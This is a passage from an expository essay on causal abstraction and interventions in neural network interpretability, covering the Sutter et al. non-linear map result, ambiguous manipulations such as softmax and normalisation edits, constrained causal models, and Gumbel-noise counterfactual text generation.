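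3. *Reachable outputs.* At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it. This can fail in principle for a model with a very large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.
4. *Enough room.* The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. *Correct answers.* The network solves the task.

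So for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an invertible map under which every swap of values between runs has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Natural runs put a layer into only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every state its own number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it everything the algorithm would have computed up to that point. A swap combines coordinates from different runs. No natural run produces such a combination, so the map has not yet assigned it an activation. But the combination contains enough information to determine what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. By the third premise, some activation makes the network give that answer, and the inverse map can send the combination to that activation.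 Infinitely many activations give the same answer, so each combination can have its own and the map stays invertible.

In this construction, the inverse map looks up the right answer and supplies an activation that makes the network produce it. The network contributes little more than the ability to produce every answer. It must still solve the task, though. Copying a run's own value back into that run changes nothing, so the unedited answer must already be correct.

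The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They compared a map that leaves the neurons unchanged, a linear map as in DAS, and a non-linear map built from an invertible neural network. On the equality task, the linear map's IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments. The non-linear map's IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the earlier finding about where the network stores its equality variables depended on the choice of map. With the most complex maps, even a network with random weights scored above 0.80.

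They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task that requires choosing the correct one of two names. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, yet the non-linear map fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect even with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 1 at every step, including before training began. These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task, and suggest that a powerful enough map can itself supply the ability to solve it.

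### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend this to researchers who have independent reason to think that a feature is linear. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find a general restriction to linear maps intuitively appealing but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Researchers without independent evidence of linearity therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title, because they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

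In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. But linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves conditions under which a linear map can tie together causally unrelated features so that they imitate the hypothesised variable, and finds such cases in experiments. More expressive maps raise the risk. In one of its tasks, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding an imitation doesn't prove the real variable absent, since the network may represent it non-linearly, and it still recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail. (A separate problem, that DAS can find pathways the network doesn't normally use, concerns how the edit reaches the output.)

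Researchers can also reduce this freedom by restricting the algorithms they test. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, proposes taking candidate variables from linguistic theory, such as a feature for vowel harmony. This gives researchers better hypotheses to test, but an unrestricted map would fit a poorly motivated algorithm as easily as a well-motivated one.

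### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible translation makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of it, so a great many implementation claims are true and easy to satisfy. Even a contrived translation lets an experimenter, in principle, change each variable while holding the others fixed. But such a claim may not explain anything. We nearly always want an explanation that carries over to untested cases. If we say a child compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by computing two equalities, we expect her to manage arrows as well. A translation that merely looks up answers gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would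 handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

They also play down the theorem's practical importance by saying that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with deep invertible networks. That is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 0.50 under all three kinds of map, and Sutter and colleagues attributed the non-linear map's failure to the map being too small. Sutter and colleagues learned the maps for the other algorithms without much trouble.

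Their emphasis on generalisation is better supported by another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names had not appeared in the maps' training data. An ordinary held-out test is therefore too easy. A test can catch a map that has memorised answers only if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised, here the names. Even then, the evidence covers only the inputs tested. A LessWrong commenter, in a discussion of a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability, notes that for any abstraction that holds on a limited set of inputs, one can construct another model that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on an input outside it.

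The demand for generalisation seems the stronger of the two replies because it tests for the fault the proof relies on, but it doesn't always identify a single map. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several different subspaces. Rubenstein and colleagues had already said that they offered no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

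### Choosing the variables before the experiment

David Reber argues that causal theory can't supply such a criterion, because the variables have to be defined before causal inference begins. He borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period, because each way of changing it is a different cause. In Reber's view, "truthfulness" in a language model is no better defined, and restricting DAS to linear maps doesn't solve the problem, because linearity is also a modelling choice that people judge by whether the results look right.

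He proposes making the judgement public. Researchers should describe each variable in ordinary language, precisely enough to distinguish "helpful" from "helpful without creating legal risk for the provider". A language model can then use the description to label many texts, and people should check samples of its labels. Researchers should publish the labelling procedure with their code so that others can dispute the definition.

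Identifiability researchers try to determine the variables from data instead. A typical result assumes that the data come from hidden variables that meet certain conditions, and proves that any representation meeting the same conditions must recover those variables, apart from their order and scale. For linear mixtures, it is enough for the hidden variables to be statistically independent and not normally distributed. If the two coefficients in the opening example meet these conditions across many inputs, the data determine d1 and d2, and subtraction is the edit that sets one coefficient without changing the other. A method that requires perpendicular directions cannot return both d1 and d2, and in its coordinates, setting a feature to zero always means projecting it out.

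Some recovery guarantees hold only for groups of variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) builds on the fact that an abstraction still holds after any invertible change of coordinates. If each learned group is an invertible function of one original group, a concept that τ could compute from the original group can also be computed from the learned one. The coordinates within a group remain arbitrary, so the guarantee supports overwriting the whole group but not a single coordinate within it.

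Reber argues that all such methods move the choice into their assumptions. Work on sparse autoencoders supports this. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder assumes a particular structure for concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts it can detect. But evidence can count against these assumptions. The data can turn out to violate independence, and coordinates found under a bad assumption can fail on new inputs or new interventions.

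Human checking can also miss a wrong label, as the BERT experiment shows. Anyone who inspected the results of swapping the "entailment" subspace would have approved the label, because the output followed the entailment relation every time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the mistake only when they split the subspace and swapped the two words separately.

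## Features that cannot be set independently

A choice of coordinates specifies which variables to hold fixed during an edit, but holding them all fixed may be impossible. If one variable is defined as a function of others, a researcher can't change it without changing at least one of them. There may be several ways to do this, with different effects.

Spirtes and Scheines use cholesterol to illustrate the problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). In their hypothetical population, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if a treatment produces a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, but 0.1 if it produces one with low LDL and high HDL. The rate in the whole population, calculated from their numbers, is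 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium, which they call an ambiguous manipulation, can either raise the risk or lower it.

A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would give a result only for the drug it used, and another drug would have given a different one. Observation doesn't help much either. Among people whose total is naturally medium, the rate is 0.61, because nearly three quarters of them have the harmful combination.

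Ambiguity is harmless if every version of a manipulation has the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider a case where the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. A medium total gives a probability of 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so they call the effect on heart disease determinate. The same manipulation can still be ambiguous for another outcome. In their example, HDL also causes a second disease, and the effect on that disease depends on the version.

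Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. Hernán, whose question about obesity came up earlier, stressed it in *Does water kill?* (2016), which calls for "less casual causal inferences". Following Hernán's work with James Robins, *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) lists exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation as ways to lose weight, and recommends specifying the treatment, such as a set amount of vigorous exercise.

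The problem also affects variables in the middle of a causal chain, which is where a network's features are. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* (2019) discusses a rehabilitation trial in which physical activity may have linked the treatment to better use of the legs. The analysis has to assume that every way of bringing activity to a given level has the same effect on leg use. The article describes this assumption as approximately true at best.

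Some researchers dispute Hernán's restrictions on causal questions. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), treats manipulations as merely a convenient way to investigate nature. In his view, a variable counts as a cause because other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in a reply to critics, object that nobody has made clear what a well-defined intervention is. In a neural network, at least, an intervention is well defined once someone has listed the number it writes to each activation, but the name of a feature seldom determines that list.

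### Setting a sum in the two-input network

Suppose a researcher treats the sum s = a + b as a feature of the two-input network. By Pearl's standard, s qualifies as a cause, since the first unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), depends only on the sum. But "set s to 2" could mean setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (0, 2), which both give y = 1, or to (2, 0), which gives y = 2.

Choosing the smallest edit doesn't remove the difficulty. From the base run (1, 0), the smallest edit that brings s to 2 adds 0.5 to each variable, which gives (1.5, 0.5) and y = 1.5. A researcher who steers along the direction (1, 1) makes this edit.

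The first unit equals 1 in all four cases, so the effect of s on that unit is determinate. The effect of s on y is ambiguous because a also reaches the output through the second unit, which is inactive in every natural run. In natural runs, s equals 2 only when both inputs are 1, and the two states with s = 1 both give y = 0. Someone who looked only at these runs would therefore conclude that s determines y.

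### More features than dimensions

The constraint in that example arose because the researcher chose to study a sum together with its parts. An *overcomplete* dictionary, which has more directions than the activations have dimensions, creates the same kind of constraint without anyone choosing it.

Take a layer with two neurons and three feature directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

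d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The three directions add up to zero, so for any activation h the three readings, h·d1, h·d2 and h·d3, also add up to zero. Starting from h = 0, adding d1 changes the readings to (1, −0.5, −0.5). A different edit can raise the first reading to 1 and hold the second at 0, but the third then falls to −1. No edit can raise the first reading while holding the other two at zero. If the readings are the variables, an atomic intervention on one of them is therefore impossible, even with a more precise tool.

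The superposition hypothesis gives researchers reason to expect this in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the hypothesis: networks represent features as almost-orthogonal directions, which lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If a dictionary for it contains 10,000 directions, the readings along 768 suitably chosen directions determine the other 9,232.

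Even when directions are almost orthogonal, their small overlaps add up. For m directions of length 1 in n dimensions, the squared dot products of a direction with all the others must sum to at least m/n − 1 on average. In the three-direction example this minimum is 0.5, or 0.25 from each of the two other directions. For 10,000 directions in 768 dimensions it is about 12. If that sum is spread evenly, the overlap with each other feature is only 0.035, which hardly matters for any single feature. But if an edit raises one reading by 1, the unintended changes to all the others form a vector of length about 3.5.

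How much this matters depends on what later layers do with the readings. If they pass each reading through a ReLU, (1, −0.5, −0.5) becomes (1, 0, 0), which no edit could produce in the raw readings. With the rectified readings as the variables, a researcher can set any one or two features to any positive values, but all three can never be positive at once. This fits the usual account of superposition, in which features can share dimensions because few are active at a time. It also means an edit may be clean when one feature is active but not when several are.

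If the coefficients are used as the variables instead, a researcher could change all three without changing anything in the network. Because d1 + d2 + d3 = 0, the coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) describe the same activation. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by computing one set of coefficients for each activation, but then the coefficients are functions of the activation, and some combinations never occur.

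### Attention weights and normalised vectors

Transformers also contain operations that tie activations together. An attention head computes a score for each token it can read from. Softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights sum to 1. Millière and Buckner describe the head's output as the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

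Suppose an attention head gives three tokens the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a researcher wants to remove the first token's contribution. Setting that token's score to minus infinity before the softmax gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), because the softmax renormalises the other two weights. Overwriting the token's weight with 0 after the softmax gives (0, 0.3, 0.2). If the tokens' values are the single numbers 0, 10 and 0, the head's original output is 3, and the first token contributes nothing to it. Overwriting the weight leaves the output at 3, but changing the score raises it to 6.

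Changing a score before the softmax and overwriting the first weight after it are both atomic edits, but they set different variables. Changing the score also changes the other weights, as ordinary effects of the score. If the researcher reports this edit as an intervention on the first weight, it is fat-handed, because the other weights changed by a route that doesn't pass through the first. Overwriting the first weight sets that weight alone. The weights then sum to 0.5, which no natural run produces, but the edit is still atomic. The weights occupy separate places in memory, and they normally sum to 1 only because the softmax computes them that way.

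A token's *share* of attention cannot be set independently, because shares sum to 1 by definition. Setting the first token's share to 0 is therefore ambiguous, since its 0.5 could be redistributed in several ways. If the other two tokens receive it in proportion to their existing shares, the shares become (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the head's output is 6. If the second token receives all of it, the shares become (0, 0.8, 0.2) and the output is 8. If the third token receives all of it, the shares become (0, 0.3, 0.7) and the output is 3.

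Normalisation can also make an edit to one entry change another. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. In a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Setting the 3 to 0 before the division gives (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1. The edit is still atomic, because the researcher set only one variable and the second normalised entry depends on that variable through the vector's length. The edit would be fat-handed only as an intervention on the first normalised entry. To intervene on that entry, the researcher should set it to 0 after the division, which leaves (0, 0.8).

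Even an ordinary side effect of normalisation can mislead researchers. Suppose a researcher steers the activation (3, 4, 0) by adding 10 along the third axis. The length rises from 5 to 11.2, and the normalised vector changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.27, 0.36, 0.89). The next layer now receives the first two entries at less than half their former strength, although the steering vector has no component along either axis. If the model's behaviour changes, the edit caused the change, but possibly by weakening other features rather than by adding the intended one.

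### Causal models with constraints

Ordinary structural causal models cannot mark a relation as true by definition. They let a modeller set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total of the two to 180, even though they add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore adds a set of permitted states to the usual variables and equations. After an intervention, a solution of the equations counts only if it belongs to this set. A variable that a constraint determines, such as the total, needs no equation.

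This creates a new difficulty, which they illustrate with temperature. Outside conditions set the temperature to 35 degrees Celsius, a constraint ties Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 degrees Celsius or more. If the modeller sets Fahrenheit to 104, the model has no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35, which violates the constraint. So they introduce an operation, disc(X), which disconnects X from its equation and leaves the constraints to determine its value. If the modeller disconnects Celsius and sets Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

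In the two-input network, the constraint is s = a + b. Starting from the base run (1, 0), disc distinguishes the possible meanings of "set s to 2":

| Intervention | Solutions | y |
|---|---|---|
| s ← 2 | None, because a stays at 1 and b at 0 | – |
| disc(a), s ← 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | 2 |
| disc(b), s ← 2 | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| disc(a, b), s ← 2 | Every pair that sums to 2 | 1 or more |

The last row is what Spirtes and Scheines call an ambiguous manipulation. In this formalism, a claim about such an intervention is true only if it holds in every solution. So "the first unit equals 1" is true and "y equals 1" is false.

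Under this rule, every claim about an impossible intervention is true, because when there are no solutions, any claim holds in all of them. With the three directions at 120 degrees, for example, no solution has the readings (1, 0, 0), so "if the readings were (1, 0, 0), the model would refuse" and "if the readings were (1, 0, 0), the model would not refuse" are both true. A researcher should therefore check that a solution exists before drawing conclusions from the intervention.

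Disconnection also specifies how a researcher carries out an edit. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its ordinary coordinates and also by its distance from the origin and its angle. One can change the first coordinate by sliding the point horizontally, moving it along the ray from the origin, or rotating it around the origin. Halving the first entry of (3, 4) in these ways gives (1.5, 4), (1.5, 2) and (1.5, 4.77). If the next step divides by length, the results are (0.35, 0.94), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.95). The original vector also normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so the move along the ray has no effect on a layer that reads the normalised vector.

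*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2019) develops a related formalism for systems that settle into equilibrium, such as chemical reactions. In its causal constraints models, each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The ideal gas law holds under every intervention, so the model has no solution if someone sets pressure and temperature to incompatible values.

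The same distinction applies to the two cases above. "The attention weights sum to 1" is like the equality of supply and demand, because it holds only until someone overwrites a weight. "s = a + b" is like the gas law. As Beckers and colleagues point out, Blom and colleagues have no counterpart to disc, so their models can represent that a constraint always holds but not which variables should change to satisfy it.

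Beckers and colleagues add that constraints can represent abstraction. The modeller puts the low-level and high-level variables in one model, and the state map τ becomes the constraint relating them. A feature computed from neurons is then like total cholesterol, and researchers can fairly ask whether it causes anything.

### Can a feature be a cause if its neurons are?

Philosophers say that a higher-level property *supervenes* on lower-level ones if it cannot change unless they change. A feature that is a function of neurons supervenes on them. According to the exclusion argument, which Baumgartner sets out, such a property does not help cause the effects of its lower-level basis. Suppose M supervenes on P, and P causes a later event. P is already enough to bring the event about, and M and P aren't two independent causes that happen to coincide, so M does not help cause the event.

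Baumgartner also argues that Woodward's conditions for an intervention lead to the same result. The no-bypass condition requires an intervention on M to affect the outcome only through M. But anything that changes M also changes P, which affects the outcome by a separate path, so no possible intervention on M meets the condition.

If this is right, and the model includes both s and the neurons a and b, no edit is an intervention on s. Researchers would have to restate every causal claim about features as a claim about neurons. By the same reasoning, they would then have to restate claims about neurons as claims about bits in a computer's memory, because a neuron's value supervenes on those bits.

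In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter formulate his revised conditions in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). Under their formulation, an intervention on X may also affect the outcome through the variables on which X supervenes, and a test of X need not hold those variables fixed. It is then legitimate to edit a feature by editing its neurons, as researchers already do.

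But the revision seems too permissive on its own. In the base run (0, 0), writing (2, 0) sets s to 2 and raises y to 2. Half of the increase comes through the second unit, which depends on a and not on s. The original no-bypass condition would have ruled this out, but the revised one allows it because a is part of what s supervenes on. Anyone who adopts Woodward's revision also needs to check that the effect is determinate, by comparing different ways of setting the feature to the same value.

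A related dispute concerns mechanisms and their parts. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if intervening on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the whole changes the part. A mimosa plant, for example, moves its leaves after certain cells release potassium. Baumgartner and Gebharter, who use this example, prove that touching the plant cannot be an intervention on the whole that changes the cells under Woodward's original conditions, because the touch is a common cause of the movement and the potassium release. Woodward's revision permits such interventions, but they are always fat-handed. Romero reached a similar view in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), which uses fat-handed interventions to explain relations between levels without causation between them.

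If every intervention changes the whole and a part together, the resulting correlation can't show that the part helps make up the whole, since a common cause would produce the same correlation. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for further causes of the whole. If every cause that researchers find also changes some of the parts, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole, although a future experiment could always reveal an exception. Craver, Glennan and Povich defend a revised account in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), and Baumgartner and Casini dispute it in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025).

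Researchers don't need this indirect evidence when they have defined a feature as a function of neurons, because the definition already states the relation. Any edit to such a feature is therefore fat-handed with respect to its own neurons. It is fat-handed with respect to the output only if the neurons also affect the output by a route that bypasses the feature, as *a* does in the two-input network.

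Baumgartner and Gebharter also require that a cause change strictly before its effect under at least one possible intervention. In a network, the order of the layers can take the place of time. A feature in layer 8 can then cause activations in layer 9, but not the activations of the layer-8 neurons that make it up. If those neurons change when a researcher raises the feature, the change is part of the edit, not an effect of it.

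## Exogenous disturbances in a deterministic network

An intervention must leave every exogenous disturbance unchanged. Structural causal models represent these disturbances as noise, but a forward pass has no noise, since the same prompt always produces the same activations. One could therefore object that if the noise is essential, a network has no well-formed causal model, and it makes no sense to ask whether a simpler algorithm is an abstraction of it.

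The definition doesn't demand noise, however. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a version in which every equation has its own exogenous variable with its own probability distribution. Even that version allows a distribution to put all its probability on one value, which makes the disturbance a constant. The gas grill worked the same way, because four settings determined everything else. Asiaee's small network, whose only exogenous variable is its input, is therefore a well-formed causal model, and its state becomes random only when the researcher samples inputs and interventions. (Adding constraints, as Beckers and colleagues do, wouldn't answer the objection, because it solves a different problem.)

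In most causal models, a disturbance stands for whatever the modeller left out, so which quantities are exogenous depends on which variables the model includes. A researcher who describes a network using only three features and an output has left out nearly everything, so the model has disturbances even though the network itself is deterministic.

For a single forward pass of the complete network, holding the disturbance fixed means running the same prompt with and without the edit. In activation patching, this is the base prompt. The source prompt only supplies the constant that the researcher writes into the base run.

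### Variables the model leaves out

Suppose a researcher studying the two-input network keeps only a and y, and treats b as a disturbance U:

y = ReLU(a + U − 1) + ReLU(a − 1), where U is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

Under do(a = 1), y equals U, so y is 1 with probability 1/2. This is an interventional claim, which describes what happens across many runs. A counterfactual claim is about one run that has already happened. Suppose a run gave a = 0 and y = 0. Would y have been 1 if a had been 1? The value of U in that run determines the answer, which is yes if U was 1 and no if U was 0. Someone who doesn't know U might have to answer "with probability 1/2".

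Pearl places such claims on a ladder, with association on the lowest rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. Evidence from one rung does not in general settle a claim on a higher one. To evaluate a counterfactual, he prescribes three steps:

1. *Abduction:* use what happened in the actual run to infer its disturbances.
2. *Action:* replace the target variable's equation, as in any intervention.
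3. *Prediction:* solve the edited model with the disturbances from the first step.

Here the record "a = 0, y = 0" fits both values of U, so abduction from a and y alone cannot determine U. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without a drug has the same problem, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But a researcher studying a network can run the same input again, which gives b the same value as before, then set a to 1 and read y. The result is 1 for the input (0,1) and 0 for (0,0). The researcher does not need to know the value of b, or even that b exists.

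This advantage disappears if the edit changes the omitted variable. The fat-handed patch that copied b along with a from the run (1,1) would make y equal 1 in every run instead of half of them. If the researcher instead draws each source at random from (1,0) and (1,1), the patched output is 1 half the time, which is the correct interventional probability. But the patch still replaces each run's own b with an unrelated one, so the counterfactual result for any particular run is wrong half the time, and this error can't be detected from the average.

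Correlated inputs can mislead researchers who only observe the network. When the two inputs were always equal, observing a = 1 and setting a = 1 gave different probabilities for y. In the present model, that correlation makes the disturbance U a confounder, because U is then associated with a and also affects y. Overwriting a on each input still gives the right answer because it breaks the association between a and b without changing b.

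An omitted variable counts as a disturbance only if the target doesn't affect it. Suppose the researcher leaves out the first unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), and holds it at its original value of 0 while setting a to 1 on the input (0,1). Then y stays at 0, although the correct answer is 1, because a acts on y through that unit. It is safer to let the omitted parts compute as usual, so that those that depend on the target respond to the change and the rest keep their values.

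### Randomness in sampling and arithmetic

When a language model generates text, a sampler picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. Experiments that compare logits or always take the most probable token avoid this randomness. But a researcher who wants to know how a sampled passage would have read under an edit has to hold the random draws fixed.

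The Gumbel-max trick represents the randomness in token sampling as exogenous variables. At each position, the sampler draws an independent random number for every token in the vocabulary from a Gumbel distribution with cumulative probability exp(−exp(−x)). It adds each number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the whole text, so a researcher can save the noise, edit the model and generate again with the same noise.

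*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, in which the sampler picks A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7 and the noise is kept the same, the sampler is certain to pick A again. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that another token can replace the original one only if its probability relative to the original's has risen. With fresh noise, the sampler would pick B in 30% of these runs, even though the change made A more likely.

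Stability also makes unchanged text weaker evidence than it seems that an edit had no effect. Suppose an edit lowers A's probability from 0.6 to 0.5. With the same noise, the model still produces A in five out of six runs that originally produced it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) states that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred.

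The softmax probabilities don't determine which noise to use. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and an edit rules out A, leaving B and C at 0.5 each. A common alternative to Gumbel noise is to draw a single number u uniformly between 0 and 1. Before the edit, this sampler picks A if u is below 0.2, B if u is between 0.2 and 0.6, and C otherwise. After the edit, it picks B if u is below 0.5 and C otherwise. If u is 0.55, the token changes from B to C, even though the edit didn't change the odds between them. With Gumbel noise, this edit never changes B to C. Each token's probability is the same under both samplers, before and after the edit, so no interventional experiment on the token frequencies can distinguish them.

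Ravfogel and colleagues note that, in general, two models can agree on every interventional distribution and still disagree about counterfactuals. They justify adding noise to the logits mainly by precedent, since the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled human choices as comparisons between noisy scores in 1927. Independent noise added to the logits has to be Gumbel noise to reproduce the softmax probabilities. Researchers who generate the text themselves have firmer grounds than precedent, because the sampler is code and they can record the random numbers it uses.

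If nobody recorded the noise, it has to be inferred from the text, a step called abduction. At each position, Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm first draws a total (logit plus noise) for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. It then draws a total for every other token from that token's own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the observed token's total. Subtracting the logits leaves noise that would have produced the observed text. Many noise values fit the same text, so the result is a distribution over counterfactual texts.

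*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles the original. Because no model generated the original, this noise isn't a record of an actual random draw.

Ravfogel and colleagues used shared noise to test supposedly narrow edits to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each edited model, they had the original model continue the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens, then generated the counterfactual continuations. The most precise method changed the weights so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. The sentences were unlikely to concern either topic, but the normalised edit distance between the original and counterfactual versions was still 10–15%.

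Ravfogel and colleagues also tested 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome, and other details changed too. One counterfactual changed the museum's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Both versions used the same noise, so a new random draw can't explain the difference. But not every changed word is a separate side effect. Once "Rome" has replaced "Paris", the model is continuing a different sentence, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences accumulate quickly. The first token that changes is therefore better evidence of a side effect than the total distance between the two versions.

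Computer arithmetic can add a much smaller disturbance, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, or when other prompts share the batch, so identical prompts can produce slightly different logits. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Researchers can prevent this variation by using the same hardware, software and batch with deterministic settings. Otherwise, they can repeat the unedited run several times and disregard any effect no larger than the variation they see.

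### Reconstruction error as a disturbance

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation x into a reconstruction from features, x̂, and an error, ε, so that x = x̂ + ε. Researchers who treat the features as variables must decide how to handle ε. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a node in the causal graph alongside the features.

To hold the error fixed when editing a feature, a researcher adds the same ε back afterwards. If the edit lowers a feature's coefficient from 2 to 0 and the feature's direction is d, the new activation should be x − 2d. Inserting only the edited reconstruction gives x − 2d − ε, which also deletes the error. This edit is fat-handed if the error affects the output, as it did in Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject–verb agreement. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted both models they studied,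 Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, while removing those of the attention and feedforward outputs did less damage.

Adding ε back is correct only at the place of the edit. Each later layer has its own error, which depends on that layer's activation and so should change with the edit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead treats these errors as exogenous. It replaces the feedforward networks with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce their outputs. Without error correction, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's most probable next token on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest predictions. For each prompt, the method therefore adds the errors back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. In the resulting graph, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

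On that prompt, the corrected replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly. Under an edit, the two outputs may differ because a frozen error, like the frozen unit in the two-input network, blocks any effect that should have travelled through it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. When they tested their graphs by perturbing features in the original model, the results were qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

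The error does not behave like random noise unrelated to the features, which makes it riskier to treat as a disturbance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. A linear prediction of the error's squared length typically explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

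They then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The linearly predictable part gave lower reconstruction loss and slightly more interpretable features than the other part, which suggests that it contains features the original dictionary missed. If so, the error can confound observational claims in the same way as b. A named feature might predict refusals only because it tends to occur with the concept that causes them, which is missing from the dictionary and hidden in ε.

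Engels and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. In follow-up work, the gap vanished when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. So the reconstruction error has about as much effect as a change that different inputs could produce.

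### When a patch answers a counterfactual question

Joshi and colleagues argue that most patching experiments support only interventional claims, even when researchers describe the results as counterfactual. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output in that run if its layer-5 activation had taken the value it has for "The Colosseum is in". They hold that ordinary patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

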